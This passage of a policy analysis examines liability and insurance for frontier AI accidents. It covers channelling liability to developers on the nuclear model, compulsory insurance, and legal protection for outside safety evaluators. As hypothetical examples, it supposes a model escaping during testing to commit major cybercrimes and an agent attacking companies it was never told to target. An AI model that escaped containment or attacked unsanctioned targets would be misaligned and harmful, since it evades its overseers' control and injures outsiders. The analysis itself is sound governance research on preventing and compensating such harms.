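The estimate would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. Developers have a reason to call their own models safe, so the survey would pay people more for answers that prove more common than respondents had predicted. In theory, someone who sincerely holds a view expects others to underestimate how common it is, so an honest answer has the best chance of earning the higher payment. This works only if most respondents are honest, so Trout would make independent experts the great majority and could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

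The fees would then help pay for safety research, through a matching formula that favours projects with many contributors. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the project receives $16 million, of which $12 million comes from the fees. If one developer gives $4 million alone, the project receives only that $4 million. The scheme would therefore fund safety work as well as provide a source of compensation.

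### The $2 billion accident under channelling

Suppose a law like this had applied to the accident that followed the evaluator's clean report. The law's threshold was $1 billion of damage, and the developer had a $2 billion insurance policy.

The victims would sue only the developer and would not need to prove carelessness. If the law covered purely financial losses, they could collect the full $2 billion, whereas ordinary negligence would limit them to the $1.2 billion of physical damage. They would lose their claim against the small evaluator, which could have paid no more than $5 million. If the evaluator were the professional services group with $10 billion in assets, they would lose a defendant that could pay but get an insured one in exchange.

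Making the developer exclusively liable would not necessarily protect the evaluator. Trout and colleagues note that exclusive liability usually governs only whom victims may sue. The developer and its insurer can generally still try to recover the money from others. The nuclear conventions largely prevent this, but an AI law that allowed it could leave the evaluator worse off.

| | Ordinary negligence | Developer alone liable, no recourse | Developer alone liable, recourse allowed |
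|---|---|---|---|
| What victims must prove | Carelessness and causation | Causation | Causation |
| Most that victims could collect | $1.2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Small evaluator's expected loss | $2,500 | Nothing | $2,500 |
| Large group's expected loss | $600,000 | Nothing | $1 million |

The last column assumes the same 10% chance that a court makes the evaluator pay, but applies it to the full $2 billion that the developer has paid out. The large group, which would earn $50,000 from the test, would accept the job only if the law barred recourse. The figures again leave out legal fees. Barring recourse would spare the evaluator most of those too, though it might still have to give evidence.

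Trout's 2025 article gives the example of a catastrophic accident in which a model escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. If an outside evaluator's careless containment let the model escape, channelling would make the developer pay for the damage. The developer might therefore let outsiders test only on its own computers and under its own rules, or not at all. A nuclear operator already controls the site where a contractor works, so this problem rarely arises under nuclear law.

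### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy point out that AI is general-purpose, digital, hard to detect, developed largely by private companies and changing quickly, and that people disagree about its risks. Hatz answers that finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful in itself. Four of the differences between the two industries matter for liability.

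A nuclear licence names one operator, which runs the plant every day, but control of an AI system may be split among the developer, a company that adapted the model, a business that deployed it and a user who gave the instructions. Channelling liability to the developer makes sense when an agent attacks companies nobody told it to attack, because the developer is probably best placed to prevent that, but not when a hospital lets an agent adjust ventilators with no nurse watching. Deployers should probably stay liable for their own negligence, even though insurers would then have to divide their capacity between developers and deployers. Channelling also fits deliberate crimes badly, since making the developer pay does little to deter the criminal.

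A reactor stays where its owner built it. A model that runs only on its developer's servers is similar in that the developer can monitor its use, change it and switch it off. But anyone can copy an openly released model, remove its safeguards and run it in another country. A developer that had to insure every copy indefinitely would probably stop releasing models openly. Channelling liability to the developer could still work for hosted models if the law were designed differently, but it would be close to unworkable for openly released ones, especially if the developer is abroad and uninsured. Protecting everyone else would then leave victims with nobody to sue, so the law should protect other parties only when the developer has the required cover.

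Borders would complicate liability even for hosted models. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, the company is probably liable at home, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. Tran considers nuclear conventions, vaccine injury funds and financial rescue schemes as possible templates for handling cross-border AI harm. She finds some useful features in them, including strict liability, channelling and pooled funds, but questions why taxpayers should underwrite a private technology that doesn't clearly provide a public good. She also doubts that governments competing over AI will agree to a binding treaty, and her paper doesn't propose a particular one. Gaps in the nuclear conventions' membership support her doubts about a treaty.

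Instruments can measure a radiation release, even if it is hard to prove that the release caused a particular cancer, but AI accidents have no common physical sign. A stolen database, a blackout and a wave of bad loans could all come from the same model. Tran classes nuclear accidents as relatively simple risks with long-lasting effects, whereas AI can cause simple or complex harms that appear quickly or slowly. Trout accepts that liability and insurance work poorly for harms that are spread thinly, take decades to appear or have no clear cause. These limits narrow channelling to sudden, traceable accidents.

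The law would also need a clear test for when the scheme applies. CSIS recommends defining in advance the type of model failure, the amount of loss and the official who certifies the event. It cites the drug company Merck, which spent years fighting its insurers over a roughly $1.4 billion claim for a 2017 cyberattack because they said an exclusion for acts of war applied. The case settled in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear it. Trout's phrase "easily could have caused" would invite similar disputes, because people would have to agree on what might have happened. A fixed damage threshold is simpler, but if it were $1 billion, for example, an evaluator would have no protection after a $900 million accident.

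Some proposals cover far more than catastrophes. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, a law review article, proposes extending a system like the Price-Anderson Act's to AI in areas such as health care and self-driving cars. Smaller, more frequent accidents in those fields will produce claims data, so private insurers may eventually be able to cover them without government help.

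AI insurers have little loss data, so it is fairer to compare them with the nuclear insurers of 1957, who also had almost none, than with today's, who have inspected American plants for decades. Trout cites a 1981 study that worked backwards from the early insurers' premiums and found they were charging as if a reactor would suffer serious core damage once in 400 years of operation. The best-known official estimate at the time was once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. This is encouraging, though the high premiums may partly reflect insurers' usual surcharge for uncertainty rather than a forecast.

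Reactors also change slowly, whereas Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every four months. Last year's accidents may therefore be a poor guide to the risks of next year's models. This lack of data changes how a channelling law should be designed but doesn't rule one out. Insurers would need a limit on what they could owe, frequent tests and somebody to imagine accidents that haven't happened yet. The US terrorism insurance programme already does the last of these by describing an attack, such as a bomb in a shipping container that destroys much of a port, and asking insurers how much they would lose. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes the same exercise for AI.

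### Would insurers make developers safer?

Compulsory insurance can make companies careless, but it can also make them more careful if the insurer inspects them, charges riskier companies more or refuses to cover them. Trout's 2025 article examines when such insurance makes companies more careful overall. He wrote it while at AIUC, but reports that the company did not fund it.

His answer is that there must be a problem insurers can fix, and the market must give them a reason to fix it. He finds the most room for improvement in catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because outsiders, unlike customers, can't punish a company for selling them a bad product. Among frontier AI developers, he identifies a race for market share, safety research that rivals can copy for free, and overconfident founders. Developers also don't fully take into account the damage that a disaster at one company would do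 to the reputation of all of them.

Trout then compares two ways of making insurance compulsory. One would require many AI companies to carry policies of about $100 million covering many kinds of harm. He expects this to achieve very little, because insurers would exclude catastrophes if they could, and the largest technology companies would use captives. These are insurance subsidiaries that cover only their parent company, and they have no reason to question how it runs its business.

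He prefers a version that would apply to only a few developers and to specific catastrophes, with policies of at least $2 billion. It would forbid captives and require insurers with strong credit ratings. Insurers told him they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover at 6% to 10% of the limit per year, but he expects the market to fail well below $2 billion. At those rates, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. If the chance of the full loss were 0.5%, the expected claim would be only $10 million.

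Governments would therefore have to create the insurer. Trout would encourage developers to set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to force commercial insurers into a joint pool if the developers didn't. Either would probably have a monopoly, which would let it keep the benefit of any safety research it paid for. If it had competitors, they could offer cheaper cover to customers whom the research had already made safer. A mutual could also borrow engineers from the developers, who employ most of the experts.

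His argument about the liability rule is especially relevant to evaluators. Courts often judge care by common industry practice, so a monopoly insurer can keep negligence claims down by keeping that standard low. It therefore has little interest in better tests that would raise the standard. Under strict liability, a low standard no longer helps the insurer, because it pays whether or not the developer met the standard.

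Insurers can also become liable for bad safety advice, and Trout notes that this discourages them from giving advice. An insurer that sends engineers to inspect a developer is in much the same position as a safety contractor, and channelling would protect both.

The weakest part of the case is pricing. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whom Trout cites, argue from the record of cyber insurance that insurers will struggle to tell safe AI companies from dangerous ones. Trout replies that insurers can still require specific precautions and charge larger companies more, which would at least discourage reckless expansion. But suppose a developer pays a premium of $150 million a year because of its size. A $500,000 outside test won't save it any money if the result doesn't affect the premium. Evaluators would get more work only if insurers required independent tests or lowered premiums after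 good results.

Trout describes his review of the evidence as cursory, and the record is mixed. American nuclear insurers employ engineers, inspect plants and can add surcharges to premiums based on what they find. Their ratings tend to agree with regulators' reports. But the federal regulator inspects the same plants, so it is hard to separate the insurers' effect from the regulator's. Lawmakers may also see insurance as a reason not to build up their own expertise. Trout replies that insurers have sometimes helped to create regulation, as when American car insurers lobbied for compulsory airbags.

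### The case against channelling

A limit on liability makes a dangerous activity cheaper. Trout replies that a bankrupt company can't pay more than it owns, so a high limit with compulsory insurance gives victims more than unlimited liability without it. This argument works for a start-up worth $1 billion, but less well for Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, whose net assets Trout puts in the hundreds of billions each. A $20 billion limit would be a real subsidy to them. Trout also claims that raising the limit far above $200 billion wouldn't make developers more careful, but he concedes that it would make them do less. Doing less is the right result if training a particular model is too dangerous to be worth it.

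Lawmakers could keep the rest of the scheme but leave liability unlimited, as Germany and Japan do for nuclear operators. Victims could then pursue a rich developer's other assets once the insurance ran out. Developers would object strongly, but insurers would not, since their policies would have limits anyway.

Channelling also removes a reason for everyone else to be careful. This matters little for small evaluators, because liability gives them almost no reason to run extra tests today. Contracts, inspections and fines could give them a stronger one, as they can for nuclear repair firms. But a large deployer often has both the money to pay damages and day-to-day control over how an agent is used, so the loss matters more there. This is a good reason to leave deployers out of the protection, but a weak reason to leave out evaluators.

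No liability scheme can compensate people for the extinction of humanity, and Trout accepts that governments couldn't pay either. He would use the fee on training runs as a kind of tax to discourage the most dangerous work. But the fee depends on experts' estimates of the risk. For a $5 trillion catastrophe, it is $500 million if they put the chance at 1 in 10,000 and $50 billion if they put it at 1 in 100. AI experts disagree by at least that much, and rewarding honest survey answers doesn't give them knowledge they lack. Trout also expects that preventing ordinary catastrophes will reduce the risk of worse ones, to the extent that they share causes, which is plausible but untested. If lawmakers think extinction is a serious possibility, they need rules about what developers may build, regardless of who would be liable.

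### Protecting only the evaluators

Full channelling requires a definition of catastrophe, a new insurer and possibly a treaty. A law that protected only safety contractors would need none of these. Two possible models from American environmental law are the negligence standard for Superfund contractors and the permits for volunteers who clean up abandoned mines.

Copying the Superfund standard word for word would do little to help AI evaluators. That standard spared careful contractors from strict liability, but evaluators mostly face negligence claims already. They worry more about not knowing what a court will consider careful. A more useful law would list the precautions for a dangerous test, such as an isolated network, live monitoring and a written record of the exact model and settings. An evaluator that followed the list would not be liable to outsiders for the test. The government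 would have to update the list often, or evaluators would keep using outdated precautions on new models.

A permit would give an evaluator more certainty, but the first mine permit took almost two years, and a model test may take a few days. The government would therefore have to license the evaluator for a period rather than approve each job. CSIS describes several laws that already reward official vetting. The federal SAFETY Act of 2002 gives liability protection to anti-terrorism technologies that pass a government review. Connecticut has authorised up to five licensed verification organisations in a pilot scheme that starts in July 2027. An Ohio bill would presume that a company is not liable for harms that a licensed verifier had checked for, unless there was clear evidence of deliberate misconduct, lying to the verifier or hiding a danger found later. Fathom, which promotes such licensing,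 sponsored the CSIS paper.

The Connecticut and Ohio measures mainly help the company that passes the check, but the evaluator needs the help more. A state could apply the Ohio rule to evaluators instead, presuming that a licensed evaluator took reasonable care unless it lied, hid a danger or ignored its own test plan. As with the mine permits, the protection could exclude anyone with a stake in the problem, such as an evaluator that owns shares in the developer.

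Protection could also depend on what the evaluator controls. An evaluator decides how securely to run a test, so it should stay liable if it carelessly lets an agent escape. But the developer decides whether to release the model, add new tools or ignore a warning. Protection could therefore be strongest for harm that happens after the report, which is also the harm an evaluator can least predict.

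Another option is to cap an evaluator's liability at ten times its fee and require it to insure that amount. In the $2 billion accident, the cap would be $5 million. The large group's expected loss would fall from $600,000 to $2,500, so it would take the job. The small evaluator would have the same exposure as before, but insurance would leave it more of its own money to keep operating. The two firms could then compete on the quality of their work.

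Victims would lose little from this narrower protection as long as the developer could pay. But they would still have to prove that the developer was careless, and their compensation would still depend on its assets. Evaluators would therefore get most of the benefit that channelling offers them, while victims would get almost none. Lawmakers could instead protect an evaluator only if the developer that hired it carried a minimum amount of insurance. Developers that wanted the best evaluators would then have a reason to buy cover, even if no law required it.
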